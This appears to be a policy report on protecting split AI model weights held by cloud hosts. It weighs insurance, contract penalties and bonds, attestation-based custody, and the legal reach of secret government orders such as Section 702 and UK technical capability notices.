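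An insurer could ask a host to state who can open its server racks, whether two people must approve each visit, and whether the access logs go to someone outside the company. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* warns that an insurer can treat such answers as warranties and use them to deny a claim. If a host promised to log all access but didn't, the insurer could refuse to pay without proving who pooled the shares. This is close to Shavell's idea of penalizing lapses in care when harm is hard to trace.

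Insurance also makes customers less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes (moral hazard). An insurer improves safety only if its efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often achieve this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites them for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information.

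Trout, who works for an AI insurer, is more hopeful about risks that companies already neglect, for instance because they could never pay for the harm. The largest cloud companies could pay for a lot of harm. They can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary set up to cover its parent's risks. Google and Microsoft have both used captives, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS. A captive is unlikely to discipline its own parent, and Trout would not let AI developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

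### What cyber insurance did for security

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would spread good security the way fire insurers had spread sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little for security. Most insurers set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so customers saved little by improving their security. Insurers relied on questionnaires, so they could learn that a company used multi-factor authentication but miss that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Some may also have avoided collecting details of incidents because people suing their customers could demand those details.

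Other evidence is mixed. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. An underwriter quoted in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) thought a company that had changed nothing in 12 months should pay more, because the threats had changed. The same study found that a customer's risk can shift greatly during a policy without the insurer knowing. These accounts rest on interviews and market history. They don't compare breaches at similar companies with and without insurance, so they can't show how much difference insurance made.

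A theoretical model published by GARP, an association of risk managers, predicts that cyber insurance weakens prevention but improves the response to an incident. That would be a bad tradeoff for model weights, because no response can make leaked weights secret again.

Unlike the mass market, hosting has only a few possible hosts to insure. An insurer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could afford to send engineers instead of a questionnaire, though the hosts would have to let them in.

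### Which policies would pay for a leak

A developer's own cyber policy is first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's losses. It usually covers investigators, lawyers, and income lost while an attack has stopped the business. If hosts pool their shares, the model keeps running, so the business doesn't stop. *Evolving Cyber Coverage* reports that most cyber policies focus on privacy and disruption and don't consistently address stolen business data. According to the law firm Reed Smith, some cyber policies also exclude certain frauds that involve authorized access. An insurer could dispute a claim on that basis, because a host has authorized access to its share.

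A host would rely on liability insurance, which pays when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. For technology companies, this is often called errors and omissions insurance. It typically excludes deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion often applies only after a court makes a final finding, so an insurer might pay for the host's defense until then. California law goes further and bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's own willful acts, but not for its staff's negligence. Many policies also exclude trade secret theft and fixed contractual penalties.

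Crime insurance, also called fidelity cover, pays a company whose employees steal from it. Standard policies cover money, securities and physical property. They generally don't cover copied data or the income lost because of the copying.

The table shows what common terms would probably mean for each kind of leak. Individual policies vary.

| Cause of the leak | Developer's first-party cyber cover | Host's liability cover | Host's crime cover |
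|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling as company policy | Perhaps the cost of responding, but not the value of the weights | No, once a court finds intent | No |
| A technician sells a share | Perhaps the cost of responding | Possibly, if management was not involved and no trade secret exclusion applies | Usually not, because the technician copied data |
| An intruder copies a share | The cost of responding | Yes, up to the limit, if the host is liable | Usually not |
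| A state's hackers copy a share | The cost of responding, unless a state exclusion applies | The same as for other intruders, unless a state exclusion applies | Usually not |

Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks. These exclusions differ in breadth. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. Quietly copying a model would probably not cause that much damage, but some policies exclude state operations of any size. To deny a claim under such an exclusion, the insurer would normally have to prove that a state was responsible.

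Under these terms, proving that a host acted deliberately may lift the liability cap in the hosting contract, but it also releases the host's insurer from paying. Losing the insurance hardly matters if the host is Google itself. If the host is a subsidiary with few assets, the developer might recover more by proving only carelessness.

### Does insurance weaken the penalty?

It can, and the effect is easiest to see with careless hosts. Take the earlier host that could halve a 2 percent yearly risk of an employee leak, with a 10 percent chance of then having to pay a $10 billion penalty. Suppose an insurer could cover the whole penalty:

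| Terms of the insurance | Yearly value of the better security to the host |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing |
| The host pays the first $500 million (a deductible) | $500,000 |
| The same deductible, and $1.5 billion in higher premiums after a claim | $2 million |
| The same deductible, and a discount equal to what the security saves the insurer | $10 million |

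A premium discount for better security restores the host's full incentive to provide it, but only if the insurer can confirm that the security exists, which cyber insurers found difficult.

Deliberate pooling is less of a problem, because the insurer should refuse to pay, except in a settlement where nobody establishes intent. A host that gains $1 billion from the theft and faces a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion penalty breaks even. If its insurer contributes $300 million to the penalty, the host's expected cost falls to $970 million, leaving an expected profit of $30 million. A larger policy would increase that profit.

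An insurer that has paid the developer can usually take over its claim against the hosts, so the hosts remain liable. The insurer may even pursue them harder than a developer that still needs their chips. But it gets no better rights than the developer had, so a liability cap in the hosting contract binds it too, and hosts often ask customers to have their insurers waive such claims. Insurers generally can't sue their own policyholders over a loss they insured, so a developer should not add its hosts to its own policy.

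The developer's insurer also has more reason to prevent leaks than the host's insurer does. Suppose weights leak with a probability of 2 percent a year, developers discover half of all leaks, and one leak in ten ends with a host having to pay. If each insurer's policy has a $300 million limit and the insurer pays it in full, the developer's insurer would pay an average of $3 million a year and the host's insurer $600,000. But the developer's insurer has no contract with the host, so the developer would have to negotiate the insurer's right to inspect the host. Neither insurer loses anything from a leak that nobody discovers.

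### Limits in the millions, losses in the billions

The earlier example of a $50 billion loss to a developer gives a sense of scale.

| Cover | Amount | Share of a $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policies | $25 million to $50 million | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| A large crypto custodian | About $250 million | 0.5% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | Up to $300 million | 0.6% |
| Capital One's cyber cover in 2019 | $400 million | 0.8% |
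| US nuclear liability system | About $15.5 billion | 31% |

CSIS gives the figures for specialist policies and for OpenAI, which reportedly arranged its cover through the broker Aon. Insurers worldwide were expected to collect about $16 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, so a single $50 billion claim would have equaled about three years of premiums at that rate.

Crypto custodians, which hold other people's coins, buy insurance closer to what a developer needs. Their crime policies can cover the theft of cryptographic keys, including by employees. Coinbase disclosed a limit of $255 million in 2019, and BitGo has advertised $250 million. These limits are well below the largest thefts, such as the $1.5 billion hackers took from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Insurers can also measure a loss of coins exactly, but they can't do the same for the loss from copied weights.

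Nuclear power shows how an industry can raise more cover. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover reactors in the 1950s at any price the utilities could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability and now arranges cover in two layers. A pool of insurers that share the risk provides $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, operators must contribute up to about $158 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors, or about $15 billion in total.

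CSIS doubts that this system would suit AI in general, because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies. That objection is weaker for the custody of weights, because the hosts, like reactors, are few, large and in known places. But there are far fewer hosts than the 95 reactors, so each would have to promise much more. Ten hosts would need to promise $5 billion each to cover a $50 billion loss.

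Such a pool could help deter collusion even when no one can prove who was responsible, because it could pay out once someone proved that a leak had happened. If two of the ten members had combined their shares of the weights, they would pay $10 billion between them. With a 50 percent chance that the leak came to light, their expected loss would be $5 billion, half of the $10 billion gain in the earlier example. The eight innocent members would pay the other $40 billion. That liability would give members a strong reason to inspect their competitors, but an equally strong reason not to join the pool.

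GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Its suggestions for covering catastrophes include catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors in such a bond put up money in advance, earn regular payments from the developer and can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The bond could compensate a developer for a leak, but the hosts would lose nothing. It might also tempt a developer to leak an aging model to collect the payout.

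### Does any policy name stolen weights?

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a host's liability policy had that wording, the insurer could refuse a claim over stolen weights simply because the host was running a model.

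Other insurers keep the cover but reduce it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. QBE and Beazley have introduced lower limits for losses such as the unauthorized use of a company's AI systems, according to the broker Assured (2026). The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may reduce cover by narrowing definitions instead of adding one conspicuous exclusion.

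Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which Fortune (2025) describes as a combination of existing AI risk frameworks and auditable safeguards for AI agents. The standard mainly covers the behavior of agents, so it is less useful to a developer who is worried about pooling and needs to know what hosts do.

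No insurer appears to have published a policy that names the theft of model weights by a host. The nearest evidence comes from Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They classed "model extraction" as covered by six products and excluded by two, but that term often means copying a model by studying its answers, and they had no separate category for stolen weights. They relied on insurers' public claims and warned that fewer products would count as covering a threat if they had checked the contracts. Glitchwire's *Corgi Launches AI Insurance as Model Risk Becomes a Balance Sheet Problem* reports that the insurer Corgi offers cyber cover for "model theft", but that phrase doesn't show whether Corgi would pay for the value of the weights or only for the cost of responding.

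Leung and colleagues also list conditions that make a risk insurable, and pooling doesn't meet several of them. Insurers need losses that are accidental, have a known frequency and don't all happen at once. Pooling is deliberate, nobody knows how often it happens, and a single flaw in the software that computes on shares could expose every model that uses it.

### Conditions that an insurer could check

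A technical standard released in September 2026 could replace some of the questionnaire. The Weight Custody Manifest, from the security company OPAQUE, keeps weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets agreed conditions. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

1. The developer and the custodian of the weights sign a file that identifies the model and lists the software allowed to run it.
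2. A machine that wants to run the model asks a key service for access and receives a challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's chip answers with signed evidence of the software it is running.
4. If the evidence matches the list, the service sends a decryption key that only that machine can read.
5. The machine has to renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop running the model and erase the key.

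The developer could encrypt each host's share in this way. An insurer could then make an unbroken record of renewals a condition of cover, and would soon learn if a host changed its software, instead of finding out at the next annual questionnaire. The host should not run the key service itself, since it could then approve its own requests. Neither Siddique's article nor Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) mentions an insurer that has adopted the standard.

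The standard is also at an early stage. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, but Pogorelec found that the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the software's logic, not the security of any machine. Siddique adds that approved software can still export the weights if it has a function for doing that, so someone has to review the software first.

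A dishonest host poses a harder problem because, as with enclaves, it has physical access to the machines. Pogorelec points out that the key service can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted that chip's signing key. A host that opened one of its own machines could therefore copy its share while the renewals continued as normal. An insurer would still need inspectors in the data center and cameras that the host doesn't control to catch this.

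## What is a contract worth when a government secretly compels the host?

The penalties discussed so far assume that a host chooses to give up its share, but a government can force it to. If a government orders two hosts in a 2-of-3 split to hand over their shares, it can rebuild the weights even though the hosts never colluded.

The developer's contracts offer little protection when a government secretly orders a host to disclose its share of the weights. A court won't enforce a promise to break the law, so the host can usually excuse its disclosure by pointing to the order. The law behind the order may also bar the developer from suing, and a gag order may stop the host from telling the developer about the disclosure.

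The first of these obstacles depends partly on which law governs the contract. Under the American Restatement, a domestic or foreign government order that makes a promise impracticable to keep normally excuses the host, unless the contract assigns it that risk. English courts excuse a company if keeping its promise has become illegal in the country where it must do so, but an objection from its home country generally isn't enough. A Chinese-owned host that stored its share in Frankfurt therefore probably couldn't use an order from Beijing as a defense in an English court.

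A government with power over the developer could order the developer to hand over the weights. It has a reason to go to the hosts instead if it doesn't want the developer to know, or if the developer is in another country.

### Which orders could reach the weights?

Lawmakers wrote most of these legal powers with messages and customer records in mind, and courts have apparently not ruled on whether these powers cover model weights.

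| Power | Could it reach a host's share? | May the host tell the developer? | Is the host protected from damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | No | Not if the FBI requires secrecy | Yes, in US courts |
| US Section 702 directive | Doubtful, especially if the developer is American | Almost certainly not | Yes, in US courts |
| US warrant for stored data | Probably, if the weights are evidence of a crime | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Yes, in US courts |
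| UK technical capability notice | Not alone, but plausibly together with a warrant | Only with a minister's permission | Probably, for acts that a warrant covers |
| Australian assistance or capability notice | Plausibly, together with a warrant | Generally not | Yes, for good-faith compliance |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Probably, for a host in China; doubtful elsewhere | Probably not | Not expressly |

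The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, the FBI can use one to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing or transactional records. These records might show which company rents a group of machines, but not what is stored on them.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader, letting the government direct a communications or cloud provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to spy on foreigners abroad. An American developer is not a lawful target. A laboratory run by a foreign government might be, if it kept its weights on an American cloud, though it is unclear whether weights are the kind of intelligence the law covers. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA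 702 Authorities* lists the approved subjects as terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. A private company's commercial model doesn't clearly fit any of them.

A host can't escape Section 702 by renting out only a building and machines. In 2024 Congress extended the law's definition of a provider to most companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, Congress was responding to a ruling about a cloud computing data center. The Senate Intelligence Committee said in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) that it expected the government to use the change only for the type of company in that case.

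Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain in force until their own expiration dates, and companies that obey them keep their legal protection until then. The surveillance court approved the latest one-year certifications on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Without a renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

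An ordinary criminal investigation is a more likely route to an American developer's weights. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets investigators with a warrant obtain what a cloud provider stores or processes for a customer, without notifying the customer. The law covers "communications", which probably include a file that a developer has uploaded. To get the warrant, investigators would have to convince a judge that the weights were likely to be evidence of a crime.

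In Britain, a technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with warrants. The warrant itself authorizes the search, and some warrants cover any information on a machine. A minister can also issue a national security notice. *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the relevant part of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, treats anything the notice requires as lawful for all purposes. Capability notices appear to have no equivalent provision, so a host would rely on the warrant's protection.

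Australia's 2018 assistance law covers foreign companies whose online services have users in Australia. Notices issued under it can't replace a warrant or force a company to build a systemic weakness into its products. Revealing a notice without permission can lead to five years in prison. Unusually, the law protects companies that comply with a voluntary request, so a host could help the authorities without an order and still be immune from a developer's claim in Australia.

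China's law, from 2017, is the vaguest. It requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret, and people who obstruct that work can be prosecuted or detained for up to 15 days. Western governments often read this as a duty to hand over anything the state asks for. Some legal scholars think that reading goes too far, and whether the duty extends to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is disputed. The law provides protection for those who help but doesn't mention damages. A Chinese court probably wouldn't award any, but a foreign court might.

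### Suing a host that obeyed

The US protections are strong enough to end a lawsuit before the developer learns anything. Section 702, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, says that nobody can sue a provider for help it gave under a directive. (Wiley Connect suggests that providers lack such immunity, but the text is clear.)

A separate part of the surveillance act, the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, also covers national security letters and orders from the surveillance court. The judge must dismiss a suit against the host if the Attorney General certifies, with substantial evidence, either that the host acted under one of these or that it gave no help at all. If publicity would harm national security, the judge reviews the certificate in private and may not reveal which ground it relied on, so the developer still doesn't know whether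 the host gave up its share.

These rules protect a host only when it helps a US intelligence agency. A host that sold its share to a rival could not use them. A host that helped an agency after an informal phone call could use them only if the Attorney General was willing to certify that an order existed.

### The secret notice to Apple

Apple's dispute with the British government is the best-documented recent example of a company fighting a secret order. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the files even under a court order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read such files. Apple then withdrew the feature for British customers.

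A judgment of Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal describes what followed (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Apple challenged the government in early 2025, and the Home Office tried to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused to allow this in April. In August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

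On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. It rejected the argument that admitting this would harm national security, since adversaries could find the same information elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators.

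Apple needed British permission to discuss the matter with American officials. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, Britain let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but did not let it give Congress further details. A cloud host under a similar notice would presumably need permission to warn a developer.

Customers found out because someone talked to the press and a feature disappeared, but copying a share changes nothing a developer can see. A notice might also require a host to stay able to access a customer's data, which would conflict with a contract requiring an enclave that locks the host out of its own machines. It is uncertain whether Britain could use its power that way.

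### What refusing would cost the host

Unlike a host that pools its share for profit, a host under a government order may gain nothing from disclosure, but refusing has a cost. It will obey if

d × e × F < C,

where F is the contract penalty, d is the chance that the developer learns of the disclosure and proves it, e is the chance that a court enforces the penalty, and C is the cost of refusing. Secrecy lowers d and immunity lowers e. With a bond of $50 billion, d = 5 percent and e = 20 percent, obeying the order costs the host an expected $500 million.

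C can quickly exceed that. In 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under the predecessor to Section 702, after that law had lapsed. The Brennan Center notes that the court held the directive was still valid. Documents released in 2014 show that the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, and Yahoo gave in. At that rate, the fines would have passed $500 million in the ninth week and $50 billion in the fifteenth.

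Executives may also face prison for contempt of court or for breaking a gag order. Obeying costs the host little, because the US government pays providers at the prevailing rate for help under Section 702. Raising the bond therefore has little effect on a host that receives a valid order from a determined government.

### The usual clause

Most confidentiality agreements already cover legal orders. A typical clause lets the host disclose what the law requires, as long as it discloses no more than necessary and warns the developer first where it lawfully can. The warning is meant to let the developer go to court before the host hands anything over.

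A gag order stops the host from warning the developer, but the contract still permits the host to disclose. Disclosing therefore doesn't break the contract, and the developer can't claim damages or the bond. "The law" in the contract may also mean the law of any country where the host has an office, and a host could argue that an official's request amounted to a requirement.

A better clause would excuse a host only for obeying a binding order from a country named in the contract, and only for the share the order covers. A host that helped a government voluntarily would still owe the full penalty, at least where no immunity applies. The clause should also require the host to prove that the order existed, in private if necessary. Otherwise, a host that had sold its share could refuse to explain and hint at a gag order. An honest host might need the government's permission to provide that proof,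 so the contract would have to allow time to request it.

### Can the host resist or warn the developer?

A duty to contest every order works even if the developer doesn't know about the order. Under Section 702, a judge rejects frivolous challenges within about five days and decides the others within 30, unless the court extends the deadline. The directive stays in effect until the judge changes it, and the judge can set it aside only if it is unlawful, not because it breaks a promise to a customer. A host has 14 days to ask a US court to cancel a warrant for some foreign customers' data if obeying it would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States.

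The developer can't easily check whether the host has contested a government order. It could require the host's outside lawyers to confirm every year that the host had followed its policy on such orders. The lawyers could confirm this whether or not the host had received any.

A contract should require the host to notify the developer where lawful, because secrecy is not always total or permanent. A host that receives an ordinary US warrant can tell the developer unless a court forbids it. The FBI can allow a company to tell additional people about a national security letter, and a British minister can do the same for a capability notice. The contract should therefore also require the host to ask for permission and to give notice as soon as a gag order ends. By then the leaked model may be obsolete, but the developer can stop giving that host shares of new models.

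Some companies regularly publish a warrant canary, a statement that they have received no secret orders. If the statement stops appearing, readers can guess that the company has received one. A cloud company with millions of customers probably can't truthfully make such a statement about its whole business, so a developer would want one about only the share of its model weights that the company hosts. The narrower statement would give a clearer signal, but a court would be more likely to treat its disappearance as an illegal disclosure. In Britain, *Further provision about notices under section 252 or 253* bars a company from revealing that a notice exists.

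American law offers a weaker substitute. A 2015 reform lets companies report how far they have had to comply with national security letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. But they have to use broad ranges that start at zero, such as 0 to 499, so a developer can't tell whether a company has received one letter or none.

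A right to terminate is useful if the developer can exercise it without giving a reason. If the developer has to prove a breach first, a gag order makes the right worthless. Terminating on suspicion protects the next model but doesn't recover the last one, and the developer may still owe the fees it has committed to.

### A bond forfeited whatever the cause

The developer could avoid arguments about whether a government ordered a leak by taking the bond after any proven leak of a host's share. This would punish a host that was compelled to leak for obeying the law. It would encourage the host to keep its share in countries with narrower surveillance powers, but once a valid order arrived, the host would lose the bond unless it disobeyed or nobody found out about the leak.

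A bond that the host forfeits even when a government compels the leak is in effect insurance sold by the host. If the parties expected one compelled leak every 200 years and every leak came to light, a $50 billion bond would cost the host an average of $250 million a year. The host would add at least that much to its fees. Such a bond would also weaken the deterrent against collusion, because honest hosts would sometimes lose their bonds too.

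An English court might accept a contract that allows a host to obey government orders but requires a payment if it does. The payment wouldn't depend on a breach, so the rule against penalties may not apply. But a judge could still refuse to enforce a term that pressures a company to disobey the law, or hold that conduct that is lawful for all purposes can't trigger the payment.

In the United States, the immunity statutes would probably stop a developer from suing for the money. The result is less certain if an independent custodian already holds the bond, because the host would then have to sue to get it back. The statutes bar claims against providers but have no provision on money already deposited. Even so, a US judge would probably not make a host forfeit $50 billion for obeying the US government. The developer would have a better chance if the order came from a foreign government and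 the host had expressly accepted that risk. Alternatively, a catastrophe bond could compensate the developer without punishing the host.

The hosts' locations matter more than the size of their bonds. A single government can compel Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and American warrants can reach data that US companies store abroad. A developer that fears secret orders should keep fewer than t shares within any one government's reach, for example by choosing hosts from three countries for a 2-of-3 split. Allied governments may still cooperate, and few companies outside the United States and China have enough chips to run a frontier model.
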